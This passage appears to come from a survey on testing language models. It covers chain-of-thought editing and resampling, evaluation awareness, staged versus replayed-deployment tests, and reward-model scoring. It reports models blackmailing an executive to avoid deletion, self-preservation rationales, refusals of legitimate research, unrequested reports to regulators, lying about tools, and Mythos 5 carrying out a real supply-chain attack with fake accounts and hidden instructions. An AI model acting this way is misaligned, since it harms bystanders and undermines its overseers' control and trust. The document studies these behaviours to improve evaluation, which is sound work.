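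In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues scored each test by roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they intervened. For AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the score was 0.44 for cutting and 0.52 for mistakes. For the easier ARC questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07. They interpreted a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled.

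A changed answer like 4.67% is good evidence that the model used the edited sentence. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may complete the remaining steps internally after a cut, or recover from an inserted mistake by getting the right value from the question, which it can still read. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that models also correct their own mistakes in written reasoning without saying so.

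A third test replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. Models were no more accurate than when they answered immediately, and Lanham and colleagues inferred that models do not use the extra tokens alone for helpful hidden calculation. They suggested that accuracy fell slightly on two tasks because sequences of dots were outside the training distribution. This could also explain why accuracy did not improve, since ordinary training does little to teach a model to calculate while reading dots.

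Unfamiliar filler can also bias a test in the opposite direction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of the test that counts reasoning as faithful if replacing it with filler changes the answer. Under this rule, a model appears faithful even if its answer changes only because the filler is confusing. The paper uses a single "..." as filler because earlier research found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

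### Resampling the rest of the chain

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues argue that studying a single chain of thought is not enough, because the same prompt can lead to many. In their blackmail scenario, a model learns from a company's e-mails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models (a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1). They then had the model write 100 new continuations from every sentence in each chain. Another language model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting deletion to explicit blackmail.

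The importance of a sentence S compares the outcomes when S is present with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(S) = sum over outcomes a of p_without(a) · log(p_without(a) / p_with(a))

If there were only two outcomes, and blackmail followed 60% of the time with S and 40% without it, the importance would be 0.08. A replacement counts as different if its similarity in meaning to S, as measured by a program, is below the median.

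A model may drop an idea at one point and write it again three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of times they must resample before the idea stops reappearing. They find the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the original, resample from there, and repeat until nothing similar remains. A stricter measure of importance uses only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

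Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Their strict importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that form a plan scored higher. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models' statements about survival are mostly rationalisation, but acknowledge that a test of written text cannot establish what happens inside the network.

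The high score for plans is partly a product of the method. If the strict measure discards every continuation that restates a plan to threaten the executive, the remaining ones can hardly end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation statements is more informative, because the models blackmailed about as often even when no similar statements appeared again.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

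Macar and colleagues then tested the older practice of inserting text. They chose sentences that might discourage blackmail by raising an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model's chain or from the same model's chain in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the test in a whistleblowing scenario, where the model might expose someone's misconduct.

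Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases removed the behaviour entirely. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The researchers also classified the text just after each insertion by whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the sentence without changing course, or shifted its plan. The table gives percentages.

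| What happened next | Resampled | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 11.4 | 24.5 | 26.1 | 27.6 |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 7.1 | 14.0 | 25.7 | 17.8 |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 87.4 | 78.5 | 70.5 | 77.8 |

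Macar and colleagues emphasise that the models ignored off-policy sentences more often than resampled ones. But in the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the plan almost as often, so being ignored explains only part of their weak effect on the outcome. Some of the shifts were also unhelpful. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about the executive's passcode and started considering how to exploit his affair.

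### Reading a null result

An inserted sentence may not change the outcome because considerations of that kind don't matter to the decision. It may also have no effect because the model ignores that particular sentence, or follows it briefly and then returns to its earlier reasoning. Only the first explanation supports the conclusion researchers usually want to draw, that the written reasoning has no influence.

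Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases. They corrupted one step in chains of thought that had led to correct answers, then forced the model to continue. They sorted the results into silent bypass (the model continues correctly without mentioning the mistake), self-correction (it points out the mistake) and error propagation (it ends with a wrong answer). The table shows percentages for Gemma-2-9B on school maths problems (GSM8K), MMLU and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

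| Benchmark | Usual accuracy | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Errors spread more on harder tasks, even with the same type of edit. Wrong numbers caused wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on the harder arithmetic problems. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from a reasoning model, was generally less likely to follow the errors.

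The labels separating bypass from self-correction were much less reliable. Another language model assigned them, and rewording its instructions moved the share of bypass among the recovered answers from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample, but their consensus matched the main automatic labels only 76% of the time. Even a perfect annotator, seeing only the text, would miss a correction that the tested model made internally.

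Jia and Mu's experiment suggests that Gemma can usually get an easy sum right even when one of its written steps is wrong. They conclude more broadly that the model's answers on easy tasks don't depend on its written reasoning, so the reasoning gives a monitor no useful information. That doesn't follow, because the answers might still depend on the written steps when those steps are right.

Off-policy text can have a strong effect. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with an incorrect version while keeping the camera images the same. The model's navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) reports that inserting eight tokens from another model early in a chain of thought helped a model solve problems it had failed to solve in four attempts.

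Macar and colleagues also found that text taken from another response can strongly affect a model's answer. They gave a model exam questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 chains of thought in which it gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A whole passage that favors one answer can evidently influence a model where a single sentence does not.

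### Whether models recognise inserted text

A prefill is text that researchers insert at the start of a model's response or elsewhere in its turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell prefills from their own writing. They asked each model harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the ones it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, its response or an earlier turn. A model detects the prefill if, when asked afterwards, it says the text was not its own, and resists the prefill if it moves back towards its usual answer.

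Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged untouched text. When the insertion was in its reasoning, the model resisted it 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases did not identify the text as foreign. Across all models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Rewriting the text in another model's style mainly affected detection in Anthropic's models, while the direction of the argument mainly affected resistance.

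This suggests that a model can override an edit without recognising it as one. Its tendency towards its usual answer may be too strong for a few inserted sentences to overcome. Models also rarely mentioned edits unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced turns in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so.

High detection rates can also have simpler explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted histories in which an assistant had behaved badly, but there were no genuine examples of its own bad behaviour for comparison. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages. The model cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed the results. Such cues may also help a model recognise a whole scenario as a test.

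Inserted text can affect a model even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions:

H = −sum over tokens v of p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and higher when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Five models each had lower entropy when reading their own responses than when reading the other models' responses to the same prompts. The difference was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

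The context in which text was written mattered, as well as who wrote it. When a Llama model was asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, it had usually selected one before it wrote anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey started its response with "Haggis is", taken from its own answer to a question about haggis. Its later predictions were less certain than when the same words followed the original question, and the pattern held for all eight topics they tried. This may help explain why, in the blackmail scenario, sentences from a model's other chains of thought did no better than handwritten ones. They conclude that behaviour after a prefill differs from natural behaviour, although they tested older models and simple prompts.

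### The limits of on-policy resampling

Resampling seems to solve the problem by using only sentences that the model would write. The advantage of these sentences must come from their wording or from where they occur, because a language model's next token depends on the text so far. If a researcher and the model write the same sentence at the same point, the continuations have the same distribution.

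Wording probably accounts for some of it. One resampled sentence in the blackmail scenario is "However, that's speculative", which responds to a far-fetched idea in the sentence before. A typical borrowed sentence is "But I'm not sure", which could refer to anything. The resampled sentence expresses doubt and also gives a reason to drop a particular plan, so the two differ in content as well as probability.

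Bias from where the sentences are inserted is harder to rule out. A model is more likely to produce a sentence of doubt when its reasoning is already close to changing course. If researchers can insert resampled sentences only where the model produces suitable candidates, they will collect more cases of this kind. Testing random positions does not remove the bias, because a random position still needs a suitable candidate. A fairer comparison would insert handwritten sentences at the positions where resampling succeeded, then compare the handwritten and resampled insertions with unedited continuations from the same positions.

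In another control, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones. The researchers take this to mean that fitting the model's distribution matters more than the probability of each token. The same result would be expected if part of the resampled sentences' advantage came from selection.

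The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, the models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences shifted the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). However, the average local effect, scored on a separate scale from 0 to 5, was slightly larger for resampled sentences (3.84 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than comments on strategy do.

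Some edits have no practical on-policy version, because the model might write the needed sentence itself only once in 10,000 samples. A capable model, for example, may almost never make the arithmetic mistake that a test requires. Jia and Mu accept that no model would spontaneously write some of the errors they insert. They defend the edits as stand-ins for wrong statements that reach a model from outside, such as in a retrieved document or another program's output.

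Researchers can avoid inserting text when the model's behaviour varies enough on its own. To study the résumé screener, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. In one résumé's chains, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the model's rate of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers chose résumés on which the model's decisions varied. The method would reveal little about a decision that the model always makes the same way.

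## Staged test scenarios and behaviour in deployment

A staged scenario replaces the whole situation presented to a model, whereas inserting a sentence into its chain of thought changes only one part of the input. Testers use staged scenarios to estimate how a model will behave with real users, so the reference distribution is deployment traffic. The estimate can be wrong for two reasons.

A model may have learned no settled behaviour for an unusual scenario, such as discovering fraud in its employer's e-mails. Its training probably included few examples of this, so its response may depend on small details. Alternatively, the model may recognise a test and respond to that, and so could behave consistently in every test but differently in real use. A tester can look for unsettled behaviour by changing details that should not matter, such as names and wording. To find out whether the model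 responds to being tested, the tester has to keep the task fixed and change only the signs of a test, or the model's belief about them.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether each of 500 conversations came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.07.

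Much of this ability to tell tests from ordinary requests came from recognising their format. When the researchers used prompts in which some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. The AUROC of an instruction-tuned Gemma model with nine billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness, including the two tests above, how well the models' activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, and how much the framing of a harmful request changes the response. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models better at recognising tests were less affected by framing (ρ = −0.79), even after the researchers controlled for model size. A high recognition score is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves differently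 when tested.

The framing experiment gives more direct evidence about behaviour. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of plain harmful requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements lowered compliance, perhaps because both suggested that the answer had consequences. If the models had simply behaved better when tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. The effects of framing also differed widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one Qwen model, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect.

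One of their results bears on unsettled behaviour. When they paraphrased questions that ask a model whether it is under its developer's oversight, trying to keep the meaning the same, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others. However, a model that answers such questions erratically might still refuse harmful requests reliably.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters internally recognise when they are being evaluated. They used a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it points in a chosen direction. They found the direction by averaging the activation differences within 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt had the model talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated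 ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7, though probes at some other layers did worse than chance. The conversations and test questions also differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect format.

At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions did not mention being tested. The correlation between the probe's score and such mentions never exceeded 0.19, which is close to what random directions gave, but mentions were so rare that a high correlation would have been hard to obtain. Still, a tester who only searches a model's text for signs of suspicion could miss information that the model has computed.

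A probe shows that information about whether the model is being tested is available in its activations, but not that the model uses it. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made models mention tests more often. Nayan and colleagues found that steering an eight-billion-parameter Llama model towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered compliance by the same amount. Random vectors had no such effect. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when tested. However, like any edit to activations, steering may trigger computation that the model does not use when it recognises a test by itself.

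### Task cues and environment cues

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to separate the different signs that a scenario is a test. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examines whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The tests build on Petri, an auditing tool in which another language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions.

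A model can become suspicious because of the task, such as a request to make its successor less inclined to protect itself, or because of the environment, such as a stilted user or an implausible file. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues summarised tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them again in the simulated environment. Comparing the original records with the simulated runs isolates the effect of the environment. They then ran the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, which adds the effect of the task.

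When the tasks were ordinary, the three Claude models could hardly tell which of two transcripts came from the simulation. The best was right 62% of the time, and the others did worse than chance. All three could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes. Making the simulated environment more realistic had removed most of its cues for these models, but it could not remove the cues in the tasks themselves.

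Souly and colleagues argue that task cues need not invalidate a test. If a similar real request would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test still represents its behaviour in deployment. The argument is sound for requests that real users make. But companies probably do not yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks in these scenarios, so nobody can compare those tests with real cases.

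The testers found no confirmed sabotage, which is reassuring, but a model that misbehaves only when confident it won't be caught would produce the same result. Without prompting, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Petri can rewind a conversation and try again when the model says it suspects a test, so counting only the final attempt would understate the model's suspicion.

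Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Some of these refusals seem tentative, since in scenarios without a user both models occasionally refused at first and then complied after two or three automatic reminders to finish the task. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused genuine requests from the institute's own researchers, including one to format descriptions of these scenarios. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the behaviour also occurs outside the simulation, which suggests that the tendency to refuse was real.

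### Mistaking real people for a simulation

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that a target is likely to install. It submitted a malicious change to a public code repository, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to mislead other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer had no connection with the test, but Mythos 5 called the people involved "personas".

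In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (November 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this belief explained the attack. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools so that it could harm no one, and added to the summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope. It continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

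The attacks continued despite many changes to the summary, so they did not depend on one particular wording. But the model behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a question about it, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

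The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. Two beliefs could distort this count in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the risk. A model that believes its targets are simulated may think that an attack harms nobody, so the test overestimates the risk. If a model holds one of these beliefs in a share s of runs, then

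measured rate = s · (rate with the belief) + (1 − s) · (rate without it)

Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs in which it believes neither that it is in an alignment test nor that the targets are simulated. Suppose also that s, the share of runs in which it holds one of these beliefs, is 80%. If it recognises an alignment test in those runs and never attacks in them, the measured attack rate is 2%. If it instead believes that the targets are simulated and attacks in half of those runs, the measured rate is 42%.

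Both problems affected the results. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate may be an overestimate. Three newer Claude models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had rates of 1% or less, but they mentioned alignment tests in their reasoning much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower rates to better alignment.

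Disregarding every attack in which the model says its target is simulated would be a mistake. Mythos 5 said this in July about a real target, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. An unconvincing test environment also does not fully explain the belief. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for doubt, such as the repository containing a file for AI coding assistants, which many human developers use. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If motivation to finish a task can produce the belief, more realistic tests may not remove it, and it may also arise in deployment.

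### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Another approach avoids inventing a situation at all. In a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. They call the method Deployment Simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
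2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The user's messages are natural, and a new model writes the response. But the older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so they can be off-policy for the new one.

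Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. Their main test forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They registered the first forecasts on March 6, before its release. On April 20, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved version of the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the scored forecasts were blind to the results, though not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors in the baselines, and the corrections made both comparisons less favourable to their method.

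The table gives a few of the rates per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.2 was the previous model. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
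| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers measure error as the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. For hate, this is 39.0/25.1 ≈ 1.6. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 across all the releases studied. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking.

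A forecaster could roughly match the median error of 1.5 by assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, though assuming no change is certain to be wrong by at least that factor in all of them. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but they can identify those categories only after release.

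The other baseline was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The simulation gave better estimates in 6 of the 9 categories that both methods covered. Over three releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall for 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Because those prompts come from real traffic, as OpenAI says many of its evaluations do, the comparison mostly shows how selecting unusual cases reduces accuracy, and gives little evidence about the effect of recognising a test.

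To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Any gap between those results and its actual rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the real system, and these differences caused most of the largest errors. Replacing GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.2's changed the estimates by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the older model's off-policy replies can have added only limited error, at least between models this similar.

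The evidence on recognition is stronger. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked where they came from, it labeled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional evaluations, such as coding and mathematics benchmarks and scenarios that test for scheming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model reasoned about being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and 0.84% to 76% of traditional evaluations. It mostly relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions, as did many of the models Nayan and colleagues studied. The traditional tests also set different tasks from ordinary chats, so these figures do not separate the effect of task cues from that of environment cues.

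### Simulating tools

A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. Repeating those actions with an unreleased model could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and the original files may have changed since. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the results of each action, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent.

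To make its results realistic, the simulator was given the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. A discriminator, also a language model, then saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%, but the model under test might still react to details that the discriminator ignores.

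In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that a newer discriminator misclassified the simulated version as the real one 42% of the time. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of internal use showed an increase of similar size, which is a useful check on the method for agents. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Forecasts can be used to hold a developer to account only if the developer keeps the method fixed long enough for someone to score them.

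The choice of reference distribution can reverse a comparison between models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the UK institute's cybersecurity scenarios, however, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code over four times as often as Sol. Astra's belief that the results were fabricated may explain part of the difference. But a model could also be safer in everyday coding and more dangerous in a difficult hacking challenge, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

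### What past traffic leaves out

Replayed traffic is unlikely to include rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but the researcher must know which conversations are risky, and some kinds may not have happened yet. Developers therefore still need deliberately extreme tests.

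Future users may also behave differently from past ones. A new model may attract users with harder tasks, and a new tool may allow failures that no old conversation could trigger. Old conversations remained useful in the study because the releases were similar, so the results give little assurance about a sudden jump in capability. The 1.3 million conversations exclude business accounts, file attachments and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts apply only to part of the traffic.

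Outsiders can't test models on companies' recent user conversations, because these are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates of misaligned behaviour were within a factor of about three of the rates in deployment on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three models and found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

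Tests using WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate, although the model in the original conversations did not have this fault. Estimation errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. An outside auditor can therefore use WildChat to estimate ordinary chat failures, but has no comparable public data for agents, whose mistakes can do more damage.

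Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a language model found any fault in their WildChat responses. For 11 models, this ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri's staged scenarios (ρ = 0.97). This suggests that artificial tests can rank models sensibly even when the rates they give are unrealistic. But Sheahan and Carroll note that the rankings may agree because both mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, in which case they would be weak evidence about rare, severe behaviour.

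### Making staged scenarios more realistic

Real traffic seldom contains the most serious situations, so testers still have to invent them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes two ways to make Petri's scenarios more convincing.

In critique refinement, the model running the scenario drafts its next step, such as a user's message or the contents of a file. A copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial, the draft is rewritten, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. In the main experiments, each step began with four drafts, each draft was revised twice, and the best was kept. The second technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside the real software of a coding agent, so its instructions and tool descriptions match those in actual use.

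Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one staged and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it chose the staged one. A score of 50 would mean it could not tell them apart.

| Model | All scenarios: Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
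| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both techniques helped, but the models still usually identified the staged transcript. Task cues explain only part of this. When the researchers recreated 50 ordinary coding tasks from real transcripts, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the recreation as the real transcript less than 20% of the time with either technique. Souly and colleagues had found near-chance results on ordinary tasks with older models and a different simulation, so newer models may recognise a simulation that older ones could not.

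Greater realism can also change what a scenario tests. Softening a blunt order to hide evidence may make it more believable, but the scenario may then no longer test the intended behaviour. Critique refinement lowered the scenarios' fidelity to their original purpose from 0.88 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale for GPT-5.5, and by less for the other models. Realism still improved among scenarios that stayed close to their purpose. Using a copy of the tested model as critic also gives that model some influence over its own test, although the researchers saw no sign that it exploited this.

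The original scenarios made GPT-5.5 look more dangerous than the more realistic versions did, and Sonnet 4.6 look safer. In the original scenarios, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as e-mailing a regulator. These acts followed an unlikely combination of documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it and no human to contact. That combination never arose in the realistic versions, and GPT-5.5 instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6 had refused to cooperate with harm when the original scenarios announced it openly, but became more likely to cooperate when the request was part of routine work.

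## Probing reward models with inputs no one rated

Besides testing a trained language model in staged scenarios, researchers can test the reward model that helped train it. They give the reward model prompts and responses unlike those that people rated, and record the scores. What researchers can learn from those scores depends on which ones the training data determined.

### What pairwise ratings determine

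Suppose raters preferred response A to response B for a prompt x. Training under the Bradley–Terry model then reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x would not change the loss, so the ratings leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

This is a bigger problem when a query changes the prompt than when it changes the response. The constant cancels when a researcher compares r(x, A) with r(x, A′), but comparing r(x, A) with r(x′, A) leaves the difference c(x) − c(x′), which no rating constrains. For example, two reward models could fit every rating equally well and both give an answer 4 points with its question, but without the question one could give it 1 point and the other 9.

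Ratings can also leave some score differences undetermined within a single prompt. If A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score differences are 2 and 1, so A should lead C by 3 points even if nobody compared them. But if raters compared D only with E, the ratings don't determine the difference between A and D. The reward model still scores all five responses, because it computes every score with the same weights and tends to score similar responses similarly. This generalisation makes a reward model useful, but only experiments can show how well it works on responses unlike the rated ones.

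### Scores for unfinished responses

Some methods use a reward model to guide a language model while it writes. One of them, ARGS, considers several possible next tokens and gives each the score

log(probability of the token) + β · r(prompt, text so far including the token)

where β sets the strength of the guidance. The language model itself does not change. However, the reward model learned from complete responses, and ARGS uses it to score unfinished ones.

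Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and still give fragments any scores at all. The proof writes the score of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens, so the score of a fragment is a partial sum:

r(first i tokens) = ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵢ

Training constrains only the total score for the complete response, so different splits of that score between tokens can give the same loss. If a two-token response scores 3, the tokens could contribute 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or −5 and 8, and the first token alone would score 3, 0 or −5. In an extreme case, the last token of every response contributes the whole score, so ARGS gets no guidance until the text is finished. This result doesn't cover a fragment that raters also saw as a complete response, such as a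 plain "Yes".

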